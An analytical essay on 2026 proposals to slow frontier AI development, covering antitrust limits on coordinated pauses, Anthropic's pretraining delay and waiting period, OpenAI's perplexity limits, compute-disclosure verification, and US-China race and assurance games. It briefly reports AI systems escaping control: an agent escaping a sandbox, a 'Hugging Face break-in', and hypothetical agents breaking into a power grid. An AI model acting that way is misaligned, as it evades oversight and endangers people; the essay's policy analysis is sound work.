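American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. If all the bakeries in a town agreed to bake less bread, prices would rise and customers would suffer, whatever the bakers' motives. A court could take a similar view of an agreement between AI companies to hold back better models, since customers would wait longer for a better product. Felstead (2026) raised this problem in June in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, after Anthropic's research institute had discussed a coordinated and verified pause.

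A company that slows down by itself makes no agreement, so OpenAI's halt and Anthropic's commitment on evaluators carry little risk of this kind. However, a company acting alone also bears the whole cost of slowing down. In the race models, both teams would be better off if both were careful, but each needs some assurance that the other will be, and an enforceable contract is the most obvious way to give it.

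*Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for companies to stop when tests reveal dangerous abilities, sets out four ways to arrange this:

- Each company decides for itself, under pressure from the public.
- The companies agree in advance on the conditions for a pause.
- One auditor tests everybody's models, and all the companies pause if any model fails.
- The law requires the tests and the pause.

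The proposal names antitrust law as a particular obstacle. The antitrust risk is greatest in the second and third versions, because both require an agreement between rivals. The first avoids this but provides little assurance. There is a strong argument for legislation, the fourth version, because it provides assurance without an agreement.

Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that companies in democracies could negotiate limits. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request "a ruse" and argue that companies can hold safety talks under a suitable structure without an exemption. This seems right for much safety cooperation. Two companies can tell each other how an agent escaped from a sandbox without discussing when either will release its next model. It is harder to see how they could agree to limit how fast they develop AI without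 restricting what they sell.

On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI business. According to the Associated Press, they alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. Public statements are weak evidence of an agreement, because executives can hold the same opinion without promising one another anything. The companies' conduct didn't suggest an agreement either, since Anthropic released Opus 5.5 four days after the suit. Still, a company's lawyers may advise its executives to say less about slowing down, even if the company expects to win.

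### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January.

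Smaller-scale research continued. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work over the previous few months, mostly from the teams that handle pretraining, reinforcement learning and running models. It was moving more than 100 others, and had begun to confine its most sensitive training to computing clusters that few people can enter. These transfers may matter more than the delay, because a company short of good researchers can't easily replace the ones it takes off capabilities work.

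Product releases continued. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The company did delay the general release of some newer models until its filters against misuse improve.

Anthropic also promised to try out a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable, though staff can still use it for safety and security research. The wait is meant to let people examine each model before Anthropic uses it to help build the next one.

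Amodei wants a much longer version in law, with a wait of 60 to 90 days that a government agency could extend. His proposed law would also:

- make companies assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using one internally
- require testing by the government or by organisations it licenses
- give embedded evaluators access at every frontier company
- let the government block training or release if a model's safeguards do not match its abilities

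States could pass stricter rules in most areas. The law would bind every American frontier company, so none would fall behind another by obeying it.

Amodei still calls a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds no explanation of how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong, and wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause if every relevant country and company joined. His answer would show how much of his opposition comes from fear of being overtaken.

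### Six weeks of delay, or three days

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic was three months ahead, six weeks was nearly half its lead.

By contrast, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though the group suspects its model slightly understates the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

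Both statements can be true because they are about different things. Amodei compares the delay with the gap between companies, and customers may well get Anthropic's next model six weeks later. The forecasters are estimating when AI will become dangerous, which could be several models away. Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime, so the training run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November. Two to three days is 5% to 7% of six weeks, so on this estimate Anthropic keeps well over 90% of the progress it would have made.

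But if the estimate is right, it also limits how much Anthropic can claim to have sacrificed. The company may lose customers to OpenAI for a few weeks, but it would lose very little ground in the longer race to build the most powerful systems, which it told investors it had to win.

Even a short delay could still be worthwhile, because Anthropic's main purpose was to have better security in place before the weights existed. The estimate measures only how much time the delay gains and doesn't account for how well the company uses that time.

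### How much a waiting period would slow things down

The forecasters expect the 14-day wait to have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic keeps it up, because the delay affects only one training run, while the wait applies to every new frontier model. The wait also interrupts the process by which each model speeds up work on the next.

The table gives median estimates of how long each wait would delay three milestones. The first two columns of estimates come from Lifland. The last comes from *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026), which is based on the AI Futures Project's model.

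| Waiting period | AI does all AI research | AI does nearly all office work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

These numbers are very uncertain. In his figures for the longer wait, Lifland assumes that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous.

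Gould and Bostock explain that the effect is modest because researchers keep working during the wait with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse. If a new model would make research 10% faster, 60 days of work with the old model would take about 55 days with the new one, so researchers lose about five days. If the new model would make research twice as fast, they lose 30 days. A waiting period therefore slows research most when models are improving fastest, which is when people most need the time.

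By these estimates, Amodei's proposal would not achieve his own aim. He wrote in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but a 60-day wait would gain only about four months. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) is harsher about the 14-day version. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85.

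Lifland is more favourable, and considers the 14-day wait useful practice and the longer wait a good first step that the law should extend. But he thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown, and he would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Amodei wants officials to block models whose safeguards are too weak for their abilities, which requires judging how dangerous each model is. Lifland would rather limit the compute that companies use for AI research and development, because chips are easier to count.

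### OpenAI proposes limits on capability

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal. They want limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could become too advanced for people to control. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the first limit would concern whether people could still monitor what the models were doing. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

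To decide where the limits lie, OpenAI suggests combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

Suppose a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Its perplexity is 4, meaning it was as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. A better model has a lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

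The measure has an advantage over ordinary benchmarks, which stop being informative once models answer nearly everything correctly. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. The second weakness is serious for a safety limit, because a company could keep its model's perplexity above the minimum and still make the model much better at hacking through reinforcement learning, the stage of training that OpenAI halted in August.

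OpenAI has promised to publish its perplexity figures even though they could help competitors. Outsiders can't reproduce the figures, because they come from the company's internal code. The proposal also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that exceeded it.

Amodei welcomed perplexity as a step towards a common measure. OpenAI and Anthropic differ mainly over who should decide. OpenAI wants developers to agree on shared standards, while Anthropic wants a law. OpenAI's approach could start sooner, but antitrust law makes that kind of agreement between competitors risky.

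### Whether outsiders can tell that a company has slowed down

A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked how anyone could know whether Anthropic's delay was real. The company might have just finished a round of pretraining and would have spent the next few weeks on later stages anyway. Satellite pictures would not help, because a data centre that is training its own successor looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express.

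For most of the year's slowdowns, the public had little besides the company's word:

| Measure | Length | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's halt to some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, longer for the largest run | OpenAI's announcement |
| Anthropic's pause of riskier training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Anthropic's blog post |
| OpenAI's September pause of its most capable models | Unclear | OpenAI's statement in November |
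| Anthropic's delay of pretraining | At least six weeks | Its prospectus and Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic's wait before using new models for capabilities research | 14 days per model | Amodei's promise |

The delay of pretraining has the best evidence. Tech Trenches found that Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus of 26 October, which said the company had recently postponed pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so even Tech Trenches, which is hostile to Anthropic, believes the company changed some part of its schedule. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company alone decides when its security is good enough to begin pretraining.

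Dean and Larsen's compute disclosure scheme, described earlier as a way to measure safety spending, could answer much of this objection. A company would publish audited totals of its compute by purpose every two weeks, based on a log of every job. In their invented example, capabilities research takes 64% of compute, and they estimate a likely error of about 6%.

Suppose a company like the one in their example postponed a training run that would have used 15% of its compute. If it gave those chips to safety researchers or customers, the share of compute for capabilities research would fall from 64% to 49%, a drop outsiders could detect even with an error of six percentage points. If it used the chips for other capabilities experiments, the share would stay at 64%, and everyone could see that the company had rearranged its capabilities work without reducing it. Knowing which of these happened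 would answer most of the commenter's question.

Shorter or smaller pauses would be harder to see. A two-week halt that began in the middle of one reporting period would end in the middle of the next, so each report would show only half the drop. If the paused run needed just 5% of the compute, the drop could be too small to distinguish from measurement error. A company also couldn't use the totals to prove that it had meant to start in November. It would have to give its schedule to an auditor in advance.

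The 14-day wait needs a different check because it restricts which model does the research, not how much compute the research uses. The logs would record which person or agent started each job, so an auditor could search them for capabilities experiments that the new model launched during the two weeks. That search would miss experiments that a researcher ran personally after asking the new model for ideas, so the auditor would also need the model's usage records. Embedded evaluators could ask for those records if the company gave them the access it has promised.

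## Whether the United States and China could slow down together

American companies made the best-known slowdown decisions of 2026, and none of those decisions bound China. On 8 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in talks with China about AI, said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, notes that he may have meant either that America would race whatever China did or that it might slow down if China did too. Game theory has a model for each attitude, and an agreement is much easier to reach in the second.

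### Two games with different answers

Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing to build superintelligence and slowing down. Winning is worth 10 to a country and losing is worth 0. If both slow down, neither dominates the other and each gets 6. Racing carries a risk, r, of a disaster that leaves both countries with 0, so racing alone is worth 10 × (1 − r). If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so racing is worth 5 × (1 − r) to each.

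If r is 20%, America's results are:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | 6 | 0 |
| America races | 8 | 4 |

In this prisoner's dilemma, the United States does better by racing whatever China does. It gets 8 rather than 6 if China slows down, and 4 rather than 0 if China races. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries race and get 4 each, when they could have had 6 each by slowing down together.

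If r is 60%, the results are:

| | China slows down | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows down | 6 | 0 |
| America races | 4 | 2 |

America now prefers to slow down if China does, because winning isn't worth such a high risk of disaster, but it still prefers to race if China races. This is an assurance game, which *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) calls a trust dilemma. Neither country wants to break an agreement the other is keeping, but each will race if it expects the other to.

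The game changes at a risk of 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly 6. That threshold depends on how bad a disaster would be. If a disaster is worth −10 because it could kill everyone, and losing the race is still worth 0, the threshold falls to 20%. So two people who give the same chance of a disaster can still disagree about which game the countries are playing.

In an assurance game, a country should slow down if it is confident enough that the other will too. Let p be the chance, in America's view, that China will slow down. At a 60% risk of disaster, slowing down is worth 6p to America and racing is worth 4p + 2(1 − p), so America should slow down if p is more than 50%. At an 80% risk, p need only be more than 20%. In Katzke and Futerman's own example, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1 and slowing down alone nothing, so a country should slow down if it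 is more than about 11% confident that the other will.

### Whether racing is that dangerous

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts the usual case for racing must also accept that the race is very dangerous, though they don't estimate the chance of a disaster. That case assumes that the first country to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers. If so, its rival has good reason to attack the data centres before the system is finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the rival keeps up if its spies can steal the work and has more reason to attack if they can't. Rendall and colleagues add that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

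A system that could defeat every army could also destroy its owner if it escaped control. It could gain that advantage only by improving very rapidly, which would leave people little time to learn how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could use it to overthrow their own government. Katzke and Futerman think this undermines the main American reason for racing, which is to protect democracy.

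This is a good reply to people who expect superintelligence to decide the balance of power. It is a much weaker reply to people who expect AI to spread gradually through the economy, though they also have less reason to race for superintelligence. It also shows only that the risk is higher than it would otherwise be, which may not be high enough to make an agreement attractive.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, an American government thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if America holds back. A government that considers these outcomes equally bad will go ahead, despite the 10% chance of destroying humanity. It would hold back if an agreement cut the chance of China building superintelligence to 5%.

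The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If Washington puts the risk at 60% and Beijing puts it at 20%, China races whatever America does, so America races too. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models such differences. According to the New Indian Express, the model has four possible results: both countries pause, both race, both would like to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. The model uses a 15% chance of catastrophe, the median answer in a survey. In the tables above, a 15% risk would produce an assurance game only if a disaster was worth less than about −17.

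### Why the country behind may take more risk

A country that is behind may have the most reason to cut corners. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models two states deciding whether to use a powerful technology before they have learned how to make it safe. The state that is behind holds back if it is far behind or doesn't greatly mind its rival winning, but takes the risk if it is fairly close and the two are bitter enemies. In the latter case, the shared risk falls if it catches up.

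In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, winning is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's victory 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. As an invented example, suppose the country behind has a 10% chance of winning if it is careful. If it rushes, it has a 50% chance of winning, a 40% chance of causing a disaster and a 10% chance of losing.

| Situation of the country behind | Value of being careful | Value of rushing | Choice |
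|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly close, low enmity (0.3) | 0.73 | 0.57 | Careful |
| Fairly close, high enmity (0.9) | 0.19 | 0.51 | Rush |
| Far behind, high enmity (rushing wins only 5% of the time) | 0.19 | 0.11 | Careful |
| Level, high enmity (being careful wins half the time) | 0.55 | 0.51 | Careful |

China is several months behind the United States in AI models and much further behind in chips, and the two governments deeply distrust each other. These conditions look uncomfortably like the second row. But the model assumes both states want the decisive prize, and China's government seems more interested in using AI widely than in building superintelligence first.

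*Safety Not Guaranteed* also warns safety researchers that if states are avoiding the most dangerous version of a technology, making it somewhat safer can persuade them to use it. This can happen in the two tables. At a 60% risk, the countries might both slow down, and no disaster would follow. If research cut the risk to 20%, both would race and face a 20% risk of disaster. Better safety methods therefore can't replace an agreement, though safety research would still help countries that were going to race anyway.

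### What Amodei proposed and how Beijing replied

The last step of Amodei's September plan was an understanding with authoritarian governments. For China he described four levels of agreement, according to The New Indian Express. The lowest is a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the third is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, and the highest is a full pause. Starting with the weapons ban makes sense because neither country gains much from letting terrorists build such weapons. A ban is therefore closer than a pause to an assurance game, in which each side prefers to cooperate if the other does.

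In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He also wanted a crackdown on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry replied that the essay was more evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, complained in the state-run Global Times that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's freely published models.

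These objections are partly propaganda, since the ministry treated one executive's essay as evidence of American policy. But Xiang is right that a government has little reason to join a slowdown if it expects to end up further behind.

Chinese officials have not rejected every kind of agreement. In late August, before Amodei's essay, the state broadcaster CCTV published two conditions for talks, according to the Center for American Progress. America would have to distinguish "a genuine security threat" from ordinary technological competition, and show that any rules applied equally to its own companies. CCTV also raised the possibility of jointly testing capabilities that could do serious harm.

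When President Xi Jinping opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China set up, he called for AI to stay under human control and expressed some openness to international cooperation on governing it. The think tank notes that some experts thought he was hinting at restrictions on China's freely published models if they caused security problems. The speech doesn't commit the government to anything, but it suggests that China's leaders have at least considered the danger from AI.

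The Center for American Progress suggests that the Chinese Communist Party has a selfish reason to care about AI safety, because an out-of-control AI system could cause chaos across China and threaten the Party's rule. The think tank believes Beijing worries more about a reckless American company than about Chinese companies, which Beijing thinks it can control. That gives China a reason to want America to slow down, but less reason to slow down itself.

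### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. At the Washington summit they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House's account, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports a similar account from China's foreign ministry. But The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted America to keep its lead.

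Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to share good practice for testing advanced models before release. Afterwards he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports his insistence that competition between the countries won't affect this understanding, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua as reporting that Xi told Trump the countries should work together to keep AI under human control.

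None of this slows AI down. The Center for American Progress had hoped for five results from the September talks: an emergency channel, a shared definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a promise to publish safety research, and a joint statement by the two presidents on the risk of losing control of AI. The governments have agreed on the channel and have a regular dialogue in which they could discuss pacing. They have not announced the other three.

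The channel could still prevent an accident from becoming a war. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Beijing might suspect a deliberate attack, and a quick explanation could keep it from retaliating. The channel would also give each government evidence about accidents that it might otherwise dismiss as foreign propaganda.

### Whether chip controls help or hurt

Supporters of chip controls think the controls make an agreement more likely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues argue for extending America's lead because it would give the country more time to manage risks and more leverage in negotiations. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI to shape its rules, and that they currently lead in compute largely because of American technology. If China had as many chips as America, it might see less to gain from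 limits on training.

A large enough gap could also discourage China from taking risks. In the example above, a country that was far behind stayed careful even when enmity was high. And chip controls don't seem to rule out all cooperation. The US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in data centres abroad, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and the leaders still reached their understanding on military AI.

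Critics of the controls argue that they increase hostility and may not leave China far enough behind to give up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces the controls partly to a zero-sum belief that whoever first builds human-level AI will win. If Beijing thinks the United States wants to keep it permanently weak, a slowdown looks like part of the same plan. The New Indian Express adds that, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, the country behind stops racing when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, not when it has fewer chips. By the newspaper's count, Amodei wrote three paragraphs about chips and one sentence about sharing incident information with Beijing.

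Export controls could also make an agreement harder to check. Bessent says that China has ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips it is allowed to buy under licence, because it is trying to build its own. American officials can learn a lot about chips that Nvidia sells, but much less about chips from a Chinese factory. Bessent thinks China is many years behind, so this problem will probably grow slowly.

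The controls give Beijing a reason to sign a deal only if America would loosen them in return. *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib, 2026) argues that China won't accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, and that America should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to get a deal that binds both countries. The paper seems right that a deal must be mutual, but threatening trade could also convince Beijing that America is an unreliable partner.

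In *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, Stafford and Trager propose a gentler bargain in which the country behind gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The United States might, for example, offer China medical AI or some civilian chips in exchange for limits on the largest training runs. When the prize for winning is large, the bargain works only if the gap between the countries is neither too wide nor too narrow. It would also be hard to design, because the same chips can run a hospital's software or train AI for a weapon.

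The evidence doesn't show whether chip controls help or hurt overall. They probably help most if the United States offers to relax some of them in return for limits it can verify, and least if it presents them as permanent. In his essay, Amodei calls for the controls more clearly than he explains what China could do to end them.

### What each country could check

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the number of calculations developers use to train a model. Governments would track AI chips and check what their owners use them for. They would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.

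Large data centres are the easiest part to check. If each chip and its cooling need 1.5 kilowatts, a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts. Satellites can photograph the buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. The power supply shows roughly how many chips a site can run, but not whether they are training a new model or serving customers.

A count of chips can be useful even if it misses some, because the hidden chips may be too few to train a large model quickly. Suppose a country hides 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. They would take about 290 days to perform 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold in California's safety law. But if better methods let developers train an equally capable model with a tenth of the compute, the hidden chips would take only 29 days. An agreement would have to lower its limits as methods improved.

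Inspectors could learn more by entering the data centres and examining records of each computing job, much as auditors would under Dean and Larsen's disclosure scheme for companies. But inspectors might also learn military or commercial secrets. Katzke and Futerman cite research by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is rare mainly because an inspection that reveals enough to build trust can also reveal enough to make the host less secure.

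Katzke and Futerman think arms control for AI in general would fail because armies and businesses use such similar systems. They are more hopeful about arms control for superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the very largest data centres, which countries could keep separate from the ones that run military AI. That distinction looks weaker now than it did when they wrote in 2024, since companies already use the models they sell to help build the next ones. Katzke and Futerman also accept that verification would become harder if developers could spread training across many small sites.

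Research methods are much harder to check than buildings. A new algorithm can fit on a laptop, and no satellite can measure how quickly AI is improving itself. Evaluators inside the companies could see more, but each country would have to admit people the other trusted. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI has a similar problem. An inspector might find that a drone needs a person's approval for each strike, but a software update could remove that requirement overnight.

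Countries that can check only some activities can still agree to limit those. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where other countries could detect them from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which were harder to detect, and the superpowers continued to carry them out. A similar AI treaty might limit very large data centres and training runs but not research into better methods. That would slow the progress that comes from greater computing power, but it would also give companies more reason to look for better methods.

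Amodei compares his speed limit to the SALT agreements, which capped American and Soviet missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, while nobody can measure AI self-improvement. The test ban is therefore a better guide to a first agreement. Governments could start with limits on chips and large training runs, and add a speed limit if someone found a way to measure self-improvement.

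Inspections don't have to be perfect in an assurance game. Suppose America thinks China is equally likely to be slowing down or secretly racing, and inspections would catch a secret race three times out of four. If the inspectors find nothing, the chance that China is slowing down rises from 50% to 80% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.125)). In the table with a 60% risk of disaster, that is well over the chance America needs to prefer slowing down too. In the prisoner's dilemma, even perfect inspections wouldn't be enough, because each country would still rather race. The agreement would also need penalties, or a credible threat to resume racing if the other country cheated.

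### Reasons for doubt and hope

The best reason to doubt that the two countries could slow down together is that neither government acts as if it were in an assurance game. Trump has called fears of AI taking over a hoax, and in Shenzhen he said America opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". A government that sees almost no risk of disaster and treats losing as almost infinitely bad will race even if it trusts its rival. Xi sounds more worried, but he has not offered to slow down Chinese companies.

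Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security consultancy Gladstone AI, reached a similar conclusion after interviewing arms control negotiators. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris calls a treaty a "non-starter" because the US Senate would have to ratify it. He expects Trump and Xi to make a direct deal only after a disaster, such as a month-long blackout that kills two million people. Even then, he says, America would lack the technology to check with confidence whether China had stopped.

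That is also a reason to prepare now. Fist and colleagues want governments to speed up work on verification technology, and the Toda Peace Institute's *the limits of a coalition of democracies* recommends using arms control experience to design checks that work between rivals. This work costs little compared with a slowdown and would be useful even if the first agreement covered only a few dangerous AI abilities.

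The best reason for hope is that an agreement wouldn't require either government to be generous or trust the other much. Each would only have to believe that a race could destroy what it most wants to protect, which for the Chinese Communist Party includes its own rule. New evidence can change such beliefs. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director who now leads a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks America could influence China by honestly sharing what it has observed. She considers the Hugging Face break-in the most vivid evidence so far of what losing control of AI might look like. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the break-in.

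America may also need an agreement less than the tables suggest. They give slowing down alone a value of 0 because they assume that a country that does so loses everything. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American companies. If America slowed down, China would have less to follow. If this raised the value of slowing down alone from 0 to 3, then at a 60% risk of disaster America would do better by slowing down even if China raced, because racing would be worth only 2. This is most plausible for a modest slowdown, since China could eventually overtake America if America stopped for years.
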